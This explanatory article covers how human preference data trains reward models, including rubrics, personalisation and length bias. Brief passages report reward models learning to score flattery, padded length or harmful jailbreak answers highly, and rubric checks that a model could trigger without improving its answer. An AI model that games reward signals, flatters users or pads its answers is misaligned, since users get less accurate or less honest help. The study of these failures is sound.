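Direct answers and structured formatting won more often across the datasets, but most other preferences depended on where the votes came from. The table shows some of the larger and more relevant effects, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Quality of the response | Change in win rate |
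|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points |

To compare the same quality across datasets, the researchers took 10,000 pairs of responses from each and had GPT-5-mini mark which response in each pair showed more of that quality. Reddit users and Arena voters favoured an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis. PRISM raters rejected this tone more strongly than any other quality compared. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF.

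The conflicting preferences in PRISM and the Reddit data may reflect the subjects discussed rather than differences in people's taste. PRISM encouraged its raters to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, while the Reddit data consists of votes on comments in ordinary discussions. One person could enjoy a joke about whether a hot dog is a sandwich and dislike one about abortion. Either way, a developer who merges the datasets will train a reward model on conflicting labels, and the model may learn a weak average that suits neither setting.

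All of these effects are correlations, which can mislead. Community Alignment's raters tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability, probably because the mentions were irrelevant rather than because the raters don't care about the environment. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question, and 75% of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model can learn a feature that didn't cause people's choices, so it could still mark down any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who ask about it.

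The regression also tests one feature at a time alongside length. When two qualities usually appear together, as formality and exactness do in the original sky replies, both can seem to explain the same wins.

Even a correlation can show which labels to inspect. Arena voters' dislike of refusals came largely from pairs in which one response properly refused a harmful request and the other complied. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no clear loss on other questions. When they recalculated Arena's rankings with the altered labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Reversing labels replaces the voters' preferences with the developer's standard, which is much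 easier to defend for harmful requests than for jokes or bullet points.

### Paragraphs or lists

Community Alignment records who cast each vote, and many raters judged enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate personal preferences. For each feature, they gave every rater a separate β and assumed that these values follow a bell curve. A wider curve means that raters differ more on that feature.

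The most divisive feature by far was whether a response used paragraphs or a bulleted list. Movva and colleagues put the centre of the curve at −0.37, meaning that raters generally preferred lists, and its standard deviation at 0.42. The next most divisive feature, with a standard deviation of 0.22, was whether a drafted text, such as a letter, came as plain prose or followed an outline or template.

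The researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. They calculated this from the part of a bell curve above zero rather than by counting people, so it depends on the assumption that preferences follow that curve. The 18% includes raters with only a faint preference for paragraphs. But if the estimate is roughly right, a model trained on the pooled votes would give nearly a fifth of these raters the format they like less.

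Adjusting for this preference produced a small gain. The researchers trained a general model on the less active raters, then used up to 16 conversations from each more active rater to estimate how much that person liked paragraphs. This raised the AUROC on the person's remaining choices by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, choosing ones in which the two formats differed sharply gave better results. The gain could only be modest, because many pairs don't differ in format and most raters already agree with the general model. The researchers didn't adjust for any other preference, including political ones, so there was little risk of showing people only the views they already hold.

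### Turning criteria into a rubric

To rank responses by a list of criteria, someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. A rubric does this with points. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) describes the usual method. Each item has a short description and a number of points, which is negative for a fault. A judge decides whether the response meets each item. The score is the sum of the points for the items it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points. Of two responses, the one with the higher score is preferred.

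Among the short sky replies, A explains the colour by wavelength in one literal sentence, and B compares the air to a pinball table. The rubric below has two sets of points, one for a physics student and one for a six-year-old.

| Item | A | B | Points for the student | Points for the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conveys that air scatters blue light most | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Explains this by wavelength | Yes | No | 4 | 1 |
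| Compares it to something a child knows | No | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| Uses a technical term without explaining it | Yes | No | 0 | −2 |

The positive points add up to 8 in both cases. For the student, A scores 7/8 and B scores 4/8. For the child, A earns 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 points and scores 2/8, while B scores 7/8. The judge gives the same answers in both cases, so the ranking reverses only because the points differ. Two developers who agree on every criterion but assign different points could therefore train their models towards opposite answers.

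An expert can write the items and set the points, in the same way as the instructions that raters receive in advance. The expert-written rubrics compared in *Rubricon* (2026) have an average of 7 to 31 items, depending on the dataset. Software can also derive a rubric from past choices:

- For *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), researchers gave a model a pair and had it propose criteria that separate the winner from the loser. They found that this produced sharper criteria than asking what makes a good response.
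- The method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each pair. It revises or discards any that don't lead a judge back to the rater's original choice.
- *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which deals with image generation, sets the weights with a regression on people's choices. The regression drops weak criteria and gives the remaining ones the weights that best fit the choices.
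- *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from experts' comments on particular passages. A comment shows what bothered the expert and where, which a choice between two whole responses does not.

The same methods can infer a rubric for one person if that person has made enough choices.

Simply adding up rubric points can reward a wrong answer. A reply that attributed the blue sky to reflections from the sea would still earn the child's 4 points for a familiar comparison and beat A, because the rubric doesn't require a correct explanation. Training on rubric scores can also lengthen answers, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric item.

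Dhole and colleagues had language models turn written rubrics into computer programs, which can include conditions. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can penalise an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a warning. The best programs outperformed an LLM judge using the original rubric on all three benchmarks, though only by one point on a set of health questions. The programs are also easier to game, because a model could learn to trigger a check without improving its answer.

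Vague rubric items leave much of the decision to the judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 600 of GPT-4o's item-by-item verdicts by hand and agreed with about 91%, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, and few were about facts or explicit constraints. A style rubric consists mainly of such qualities, so its scores probably depend more on the choice of judge.

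### When neither response has an obvious fault

Reward models do well on tests in which the worse answer contains an error or breaks an instruction. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested them on pairs in which neither text has such a flaw. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising.

Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic check removed those with serious grammatical or factual errors. Eleven trained raters scored the rest on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. The researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of its three raters preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

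| Type of judge | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary reward models | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| Fourteen LLM judges | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Three reasoning reward models | 64.6% | 50.3–81.8% |

The averages cover both languages, and guessing would score 50%. The reasoning reward models write out an argument before giving a verdict. The best of them scored 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. On average, the reasoning models beat ordinary reward models by about 12 points. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the accuracy of reasoning reward models in general, about 30 points above the ordinary ones.

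Writing out an argument can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model used as an LLM judge, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7%. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The figures for ordinary reward models are also questionable. One of the four models was built for mathematics, and two have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error.

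The benchmark shows that a reward model can do well on correctness and still predict poorly which story people prefer. It doesn't show that the preference can't be written down. The raters had eight hours of training and detailed guidelines, while the LLM judges were only asked to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. With the full guidelines, the judges might have agreed with the raters more often.

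### Preferences that resist description

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how much of a preference can be put into words. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected decisions people had already made, such as which stories Reddit users upvoted, which papers a conference accepted and which answers won prizes. They built 42 prediction tasks from these decisions.

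For each task, they compared three ways of predicting the decisions:

- **Programs only.** Code checks things such as whether a software change passes its tests.
- **Programs and written criteria.** An LLM judge also scores each text on criteria such as "no stumbles read aloud", and another model learns how to combine the scores.
- **The full model.** A language model trains on the texts and decisions themselves, along with the scores. It can pick up patterns that nobody has described.

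The articulability gap is the full model's AUROC minus the AUROC of the programs and written criteria. For upvotes on Reddit stories, the full model scored 0.792 and the criteria scored 0.665, a gap of 0.127. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the criteria achieved 57% of the full model's improvement over chance (0.165 of 0.292).

| What the model had to predict | Share captured by programs and written criteria |
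|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories | 57% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Upvotes for jokes | about 85% |
| Stories in "best of" lists | 100% |

The share was at least 74% in every mathematics task and at least 72% in every coding task. The result for jokes surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be especially hard to describe. One of the best criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal, which is easy to put into words but hard to check with a program. Another was "virality/shareability", which is close to asking the judge to predict the upvotes, so 85% is a generous estimate of how well anyone can explain why a joke is funny.

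Popular votes were generally harder to capture in written criteria than experts' selections, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in a decision. If the same holds for chatbots, written criteria would explain a public vote such as Arena's less well than the judgments of a small trained team. This is only a guess, because none of the 42 tasks involves choosing between chatbot answers.

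Two people read 50 texts from each task that scored highly with the full model but not with the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but a judge can't reliably recognise these qualities from their names alone. The researchers tried to turn such observations into further criteria, but never closed more than 0.025 of the gap.

In 13 of 16 tasks where people had chosen among several texts, such as answers to one question, the full model ranked their favourite first more often than the criteria did. For upvoted stories, the advantage was about six percentage points.

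Spangher and colleagues then tested what happens when a developer selects text by the written criteria. They generated 18 responses to each prompt, added responses written by people, and ranked them all with both the full model and the criteria-based model. The full model's top response was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, while the criteria-based model's top response was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. Selecting by the written criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preferences than selecting by the full model lost of the stated ones. The researchers didn't train a language model on either ranking or ask people which of the top responses they liked, so the effect on a finished chatbot is still unknown.

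One of their examples suggests that weights may be part of the problem. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that met every item on rising tension and payoff but neither item on voice. The full model chose a first-person account that met both items on voice but none on tension and payoff. Because the rubric already covered voice, different weights could have changed the winner without any new wording.

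### Would a better rubric or judge close the gap?

The obvious objection is that the written criteria were poor, so the researchers tested whether they had missed some, worded others badly or used a judge that couldn't apply them.

For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.668. They also adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find. If a share μ of the criteria in the latest round of searching is new, and that round improved predictions by *G*, the method's upper bound on the improvement from all the missing criteria is *G* × μ/(1 − μ). When half the criteria are new, this bound equals *G*.

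This limit assumes that the search finds the most useful criteria first. According to the paper's main text, the limit held in all 30 checks against later rounds, but an appendix reports that it clearly failed after the first round in the task of predicting the BBC's most-read articles. In four tasks, including that one, the missing criteria could account for the whole gap. For jokes, one overlooked criterion as valuable as the best round of searching might be enough to close the gap. For stories, it would have to be 22 times as valuable, which is hard to believe.

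The researchers estimate that perfect wording would add at most 0.05 to the AUROC and an ideal judge at most 0.031. They report that the full model would still outperform the criteria with both improvements. Stronger judges did help. On stories, the criteria scored 0.619 with the weakest of five judges and 0.660 with the strongest. The judges in these comparisons were all open models with no more than 70 billion parameters, so the estimate for an ideal judge is an extrapolation.

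Combining the criteria scores in several other ways made no difference. The scores also couldn't reproduce the full model's ranking, and the part they missed accounted for 85% of the gap on stories.

The full model could also have an unfair advantage, because upvotes depend on things like the time of day someone posts. The researchers corrected for the irrelevant clues they found. On stories, correcting for 70 of them lowered the full model's score from 0.79 to 0.74, which narrows the gap from about 0.13 to about 0.08. Any clues they missed would make the remaining gap look larger than it is.

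The strongest objection, which the study couldn't test, is that experts might write better criteria. Someone who has edited fiction for 20 years, for example, might describe a good story far better than a general list can. The study's criteria came from language models and from a collection of 53,413 published standards, guidelines and community rules, and no expert wrote a rubric for any of the tasks. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have proved that the gap consists of knowledge people can't express. But their tests make it unlikely that a longer list of the same sort would be enough for stories or citations.

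Before relying on a rubric, a developer can run a similar comparison by setting aside some of the raters' choices and checking how well the rubric and an ordinary reward model predict them. If the rubric does about as well, it is the better tool, because people can read and correct it. If it does much worse, reading the pairs it gets wrong may reveal a missing item or a bad weight. If the developer finds neither, they should keep using the reward model or asking people, at least for the kinds of writing where the rubric fails.

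## Choosing between one reward for everyone and several

Suppose that 60% of readers want a short answer and 40% want a long one, and that repeated judgements show these preferences are consistent. The developer can train one reward model on all the votes, or one whose score depends on the request or the reader.

### What one score does to a split vote

A single reward model would score the short answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. This gap accurately reflects the vote, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts it back into 60%. The minority loses out when the developer trains a language model to maximise the score. The short answer always scores higher, so the language model can end up giving it to everyone.

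RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this only if it is strong. Suppose the model starts out writing short and long answers equally often. With a penalty of strength β, the odds that the best policy writes a short answer are 1.5^(1/β) to 1. Short answers make up 60% of its output when β is 1, which matches the vote, and 98% when β is 0.1.

Matching raters' 60/40 split between short and long answers doesn't help readers either. If the model picks a length at random in those proportions, a reader gets the preferred length only 52% of the time, which is also how often two randomly chosen raters agree. Giving everyone the short answer satisfies 60%. A developer who knows nothing about the reader can't beat that figure, so doing better requires information about the request or the person.

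### When the majority's favourite loses

With three or more responses, the one most people prefer may not get the highest score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or criterion. They proved that with hidden context, ordinary preference training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response one point for each rival it beats on each ballot.

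Suppose raters rank the short sky reply A, the long reply C, and a third reply G, which is C with headings. Of these raters, 55% rank them A, C, G and 45% rank them C, G, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each reply to each of the others.

| Response | Against A | Against C | Against G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| C (long, plain) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
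| G (long, with headings) | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

C comes first, although 55% of raters prefer A to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an average instead of a total, which gives the same order.

This happens because, when the formula best fits the votes, the wins it predicts for each response add up to the wins that response actually had. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the response with the most wins gets the highest score. If A's score is 0, C's is 0.53 and G's is −0.99. The reward model then predicts that C will beat A 63% of the time, but C won only 45%.

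Including G changes the result, even though it is nobody's favourite. Without it, A would beat C by 55 to 45. A developer who includes many badly formatted long responses in a dataset could therefore raise the scores of the plain long ones. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is equally likely to come up, and that the model can give any response any score. Real datasets have only a few responses per prompt, so scores learned from them will follow the Borda order less exactly.

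Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If everyone who prefers A falsely claims to prefer G to C, C's total falls to 0.90 and G's rises to 1.00, so A wins with 1.10. A crowd worker paid per comparison has little reason to lie, but an organised group that wanted to change a chatbot might do so.

### A defect or a fair compromise

Whether C should win depends on how strongly readers prefer some replies to others. Suppose readers could rate each reply from 0 to 10 by how much they value it. Both rows below fit the same rankings.

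| | Majority's values for A, C, G | Minority's values for A, C, G | Average for A | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority hardly minds | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 5.50 | 9.45 |
| Majority minds a lot | 10, 1, 0 | 9, 10, 9.5 | 9.55 | 5.05 |

In the top row, C is a fair compromise because the majority loses almost nothing and the minority avoids a reply that is useless to them. In the bottom row, C's win is a defect because the majority loses a great deal and the minority gains very little. The votes are identical in both cases, so a reward model trained on them can't distinguish the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone.

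Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves most customers a little reading, but a poorer student may miss information they need to afford college.

Borda count can agree with average value, for example when hidden factors shift the value of each response independently and with the same distribution, as random errors might. A taste for long answers doesn't meet this condition, because it raises the value of all long responses together.

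For style, the compromise is often acceptable, since a reader who wanted a short answer can skim a plain long one. It is less acceptable when one group can't use the winning response at all, as when readers with limited English get dense technical prose. Votes don't show how much the difference matters to people, so the developer has to ask them.

### Conditioning the score on a criterion

Sometimes the hidden factor is the criterion raters used. Raters chose the more helpful response in part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and the more harmless one in the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

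| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without saying which | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model still scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. A reward model that predicts a spread of opinion can flag such conflicts, but it can't determine which criterion the developer wants. The developer can specify that directly.

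Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the reward model a context along with the prompt and the response. The context can be a criterion, a description of the situation or a profile of the user. To test whether models use the context, they had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples, paired so that changing the context reverses which response wins. In one pair, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response about vitamins and history wins if the criterion is nutritional and historical fact, but the one about restaurant profits wins if it is economic impact. A model that ignores the criterion can score above 50% on these pairs only by luck.

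| Judge | No context | Stated criterion | Description of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a reward model | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral RM, a reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral RM after training on similar pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 examples of each kind) | – | 97% | 95% |

Stating the criterion worked better than describing a situation, such as a student preparing for a business competition, because a description left the model to work out which qualities mattered. The researchers deliberately made the examples easy to judge, so real requests will probably produce lower scores. On a separate dataset that used general instructions to the chatbot as context, the specially trained model scored 78.7% and the original Mistral RM 67.9%.

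Context can also have little effect on a model's choices. Pitis and colleagues tested models on votes from Chatbot Arena with an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings. A model that followed it would mostly choose the responses that voters had rejected. UltraRM still matched the voters' choices on 71.9% of pairs, down from 77.1% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo matched them on 39.3% and the specially trained model on 51.8%. A developer who adds "prefer the shorter answer" to a reward model's input should therefore also try "prefer the longer answer" and check that the higher-rated answer changes.

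Pitis and colleagues show that a reward model's error is at most its error when given the right context plus the change in its score when given the wrong one. Suppose C is worth 2 points more than A to a physics student. The reward model would put C ahead by 1.5 points if the context said the reader was a student, and behind by 1 point if it said the reader was a child. If the student is mistaken for a child, the model is off by 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from inaccurate scoring for students and 2.5 from the mistaken context. Finding out who is asking would remove the 2.5, whereas collecting more votes from students would reduce only the 0.5.

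### Conditioning the score on a person

When two people make the same request for the same purpose but want different answers, the reward model needs information about the person. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo choose between pairs of responses as five invented people would, then infer each person's profile from a sample of those choices. Without a profile, the specially trained reward model predicted 52.8% of the choices on average. This rose to 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the original profile. For two of the five people, the model without a profile did worse than guessing, at 31% and 37%, because its default assumptions conflicted with their tastes. Real people are likely to be less consistent than a language model playing a role.

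*PerSPL* (2026) divides personalised reward models into three families:

- **Personal input:** everyone shares one model, which also receives a description of the person, some of their past choices or a numerical code learned from them.
- **Personal parameters:** everyone shares most of the model, and each person has a small added part.
- **Meta-learning:** the developer trains a starting model that a few examples can adapt to a new person.

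LoRe, which *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) takes as its starting point, shows how little each person's part can contain. A shared model gives every response a score on each of *K* qualities, and every person has a weight for each quality. The reward for person *u* is the weighted sum:

r_u = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Suppose the qualities are brevity and formality. A scores 1 for brevity and C scores −1. Both score 1 for formality, so formality doesn't affect the choice between them. For someone whose weight on brevity is 0.8, A leads by 1.6 points and has an 83% chance of being chosen. For someone whose weight is −0.8, the chance is 17%. The method has to learn only *K* numbers for each new person. However, it finds the qualities by fitting people's choices, so they have no names, and one of them could easily mix brevity with something else.

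### Letting users choose

Users can also state their own preferences, which spares the developer from inferring them. The main chatbots offer this in different ways.

- **ChatGPT** has seven styles, and its separate controls for tone and formatting each have "More", "Default" and "Less" settings. OpenAI offers no such control for length, so a user who wants shorter answers can pick the Efficient style, which is also plainer, or write an instruction.
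- **Claude** used to have Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, a help page from mid-2026, the company is removing all three. Users can write general instructions instead, or save a style as a "skill" and turn it on with a typed command.
- **Gemini** lets users adjust the length, simplicity and tone of an answer they have already received, as Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* explains. In its office software, Google also lets users save up to 1,000 instructions, such as always using short sentences. Google (2026) began a further rollout of these instructions across Drive, Chat, Gmail, Sheets and Slides in September.
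- **Microsoft 365 Copilot** accepts written instructions, and Microsoft says that it also remembers preferences from earlier conversations.

A written instruction can express preferences that a preset can't, such as "short answers about code, long ones about history". But users need to know what they want and be able to describe it, while a menu shows them some options.

A style setting also needs limits. A person who likes jokes may not want them in a job application, so OpenAI doesn't automatically apply the chosen personality to emails, code or résumés that a user requests. Saved memories and instructions can also override the personality.

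These controls still need a suitable reward model. If the reward model always scores long answers higher, training will favor long answers even for users who ask for short ones. The score has to depend on the user's setting, so the developer is again conditioning the reward model on a criterion, but now the user supplies it.

### Whether models can use a profile

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and LLM judges could pick the response that suits a particular user. It built 288 user profiles by combining 18 sets of values, taken from answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences, which covered verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, with two options for each. GPT-4o answered 24 questions from opposing points of view, then rewrote the answers in the different styles. Crossing these answers with the user profiles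 gave 165,888 comparisons.

The best of six models chose the right response about 75% of the time when it received the full profile, compared with 42% when it received none. With only the relevant preferences, accuracy was above 99%. This was partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just those preferences, but it still shows that the comparisons were clear enough to judge. The full profile contained about 200 statements of values and four of style, so much of the difficulty was probably in finding the few relevant ones.

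Without a profile, the models generally chose colder responses that were harder to read. Most also favoured longer responses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured concise ones. The profile of a user who wants short, warm answers would have to overcome these defaults to make any difference.

Ghate and colleagues then had models choose between a response that matched only the user's values and one that matched only the user's preferred style. With no instruction about which mattered more, the models chose the one with the right style about 33 percentage points more often. The bias remained when the profile contained four statements of each kind. This suggests that models act on style preferences easily, perhaps too easily. The test didn't include factual errors, so it doesn't show whether a model would choose a false answer because it had the right tone. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer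 ones may be better at using long profiles.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested needs that depend more on content. They took 2,830 questions from different users in an existing dataset, which lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet these criteria and another to avoid them. When people rated how well the responses met the criteria, those written to meet them scored between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5, and the others scored about 1.5.

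The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. The models received no information about the user in this test, so they could judge the responses only by general standards. Ma and colleagues attribute the scores to an overlap between what the individual wanted and what most people would want. In the human ratings, the chosen responses scored at least 4.9 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6. These ratings support the researchers' explanation but contradict their claim that the two kinds of response differed only in personal fit.

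Adding each user's past questions to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Having another model turn those questions into a short list of likely criteria worked better, and often raised accuracy above the starting level. When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's true criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. As in EVALUESTEER, the models had much more trouble working out which preference applied than applying one that had been stated.

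Ma and colleagues' results give only weak support to their claim that their benchmark is a good guide to which reward model will train the best chatbot. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and 0.37 when it guided training. The model that did worst on the benchmark came second on both measures of answer quality. Developers should therefore also test reward models on finished answers.

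### Learning a personal rubric

If stated criteria work well, one solution is to learn a rubric for each person. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this using texts the person has written.

1. A language model reads some of the texts and proposes criteria, each about a single feature of style, structure or content.
2. An LLM judge checks every criterion against those texts. With the strictest setting, a criterion survives only if all the texts meet it.
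3. During training, the rubric writer earns a higher reward when the person's next real text scores above imitations of it by other language models.

The researchers tried this on product reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. The table shows how many texts met every item in the person's rubric, for the version of the method with the best overall margins.

| Text | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines |
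|---|---|---|---|
| By the person | 93% | 85% | 83% |
| By the most successful imitator | 91% | 77% | 81% |
| By a model without the person's history | 27% | 22% | 33% |

The rubrics easily separated a person's writing from generic text but barely separated it from the best imitations, which came from models trained on people's past writing. Either those imitations were very good, or the rubrics did not capture the remaining differences. The third step seems necessary. When the researchers trained the rubric writer only to produce criteria that the person's own text would meet, nearly every text passed in two of the three tasks, regardless of its source.

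This kind of rubric also describes how people write, which may not be how they want a chatbot to write to them. Someone who posts two-line reviews may want a full page on how to repair a boiler. Qiu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to choose between responses, so their results don't show that readers prefer the texts their rubrics favour.

Judging personalised answers is also difficult for people who aren't the intended reader. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained raters agreed only moderately about which answers suited a given user. Scores from reward models trained on such ratings correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well. The obvious remedy is to ask the users themselves.

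### The case against personalising

Most people provide very little data. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a test on summaries of Reddit posts allowed 50 labelled pairs for adapting the model to a new user, far more than most chatbot users would provide. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, with accuracy on Chatbot Arena data of 60% with one past choice per user, 65% with two and 73% with three or four. But the method relies heavily on what it has learned from other people, and three choices can cover only a few of the ways someone's preferences might differ from the average. For example, if none of the three involved a long answer, they can't show whether the user likes long answers.

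Preferences also change. *PAFO* (2026), which aims to make personalised reward models fairer across users, assumes that each person's preferences stay stable, but acknowledges as a limitation that they may vary with time, task and stage of the conversation. Someone who asked for brief answers while fixing a server might want a long one that evening about a medical diagnosis. A system that had learned to give this person brief answers would make the second one too short, and the user might not know why.

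Flattery is a more serious concern. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, a personal reward model will learn to score agreement highly, and the user will see less and less disagreement. In a shared reward model, opposing opinions partly cancel out. People complained about flattery before fine-grained controls existed, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* presented ChatGPT's settings as a way to reduce it. So giving people control may help with a flattering tone, even if learning from their choices makes flattering content worse.

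The same process could narrow the range of views a person sees. A reward model given someone's political views could favour answers from one side, even if nobody asked for that. Ghate and colleagues warn that techniques for adapting to people's values could also help to push them towards an ideology. They call for systems to get permission before profiling users and to let them inspect and delete their profiles. These risks are plausible, but the experiments on EVALUESTEER don't measure whether personalisation changes anyone's opinions.

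A developer can personalise style and leave content alone. A shared reward model first filters out answers that are false, unsafe or incomplete, and the personal score is used only to rank the rest. A false answer is therefore rejected even if the user would prefer it for agreeing with them. OpenAI applies a similar principle to ChatGPT, where changing the personality is not supposed to change its abilities or safety rules.

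But the boundary isn't always clear. Choosing A over C for brevity also means losing some facts, so the shared standard needs a list of required ones. Confidence is even harder to treat as style. EVALUESTEER lists it next to warmth, but a sentence that sounds certain makes a different claim from one that expresses doubt. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments also missed more errors in assertive texts. So confidence should depend on the evidence, whatever the reader prefers. Warmth is probably safe to personalise as long as it affects greetings and phrasing, not whether the chatbot points out a mistake.

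### A rule for choosing

Guessing each reader's taste is worthwhile only if the probability of guessing correctly, *q*, is greater than the share of readers in the majority. Giving everyone the majority's choice satisfies that share of readers, while guessing satisfies a share *q*. This comparison assumes that a wrong answer bothers everyone equally.

For the 60–40 split on length, a system that predicts each reader's preference correctly 75% of the time would satisfy 15 more readers in every 100 than always following the majority. Movva and colleagues estimate that about 82% of raters preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, and in that case the same system would satisfy about seven fewer. A better system would depart from the majority's choice only when it had strong evidence about the person.

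A developer can then work through the options in order:

1. Use one reward for everyone for facts, safety and how certain an answer should sound.
2. If raters agree once they know the reader and the purpose, condition the reward on that information. This needs no personal data beyond the request.
3. If they still disagree about style, let users set it. Make the majority's choice the default, unless it is much worse for the minority than the alternative would be for the majority.
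4. Infer a preference only for users who haven't set one, and only if the guesses beat the default on choices that the system hasn't seen. Show users what the system has inferred and let them change it.

For a new product, the third option is usually the place to start. It works from a user's first day, and the settings people choose show their tastes more clearly than their votes on pairs of responses that differ in several ways.

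## Keeping length and formatting from standing in for quality

Many reward models score longer answers higher regardless of content, even when they were trained on ratings from people who only slightly preferred long answers. Headings, lists and bold text inflate scores in the same way.

### How a slight preference produces long answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on each of three datasets, then used it to train a small language model. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD consists of dialogues with automatically generated labels.

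| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Tokens are words or parts of words. The correlation compares eight answers to the same prompt, and the bottom row compares answers of similar length from before and after training.

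WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often, yet the reward model's scores closely tracked length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs. When the models scored two responses far apart, they usually gave the longer one the higher score, even in pairs where raters had preferred the shorter one. Length may be easier to learn than accuracy or clarity.

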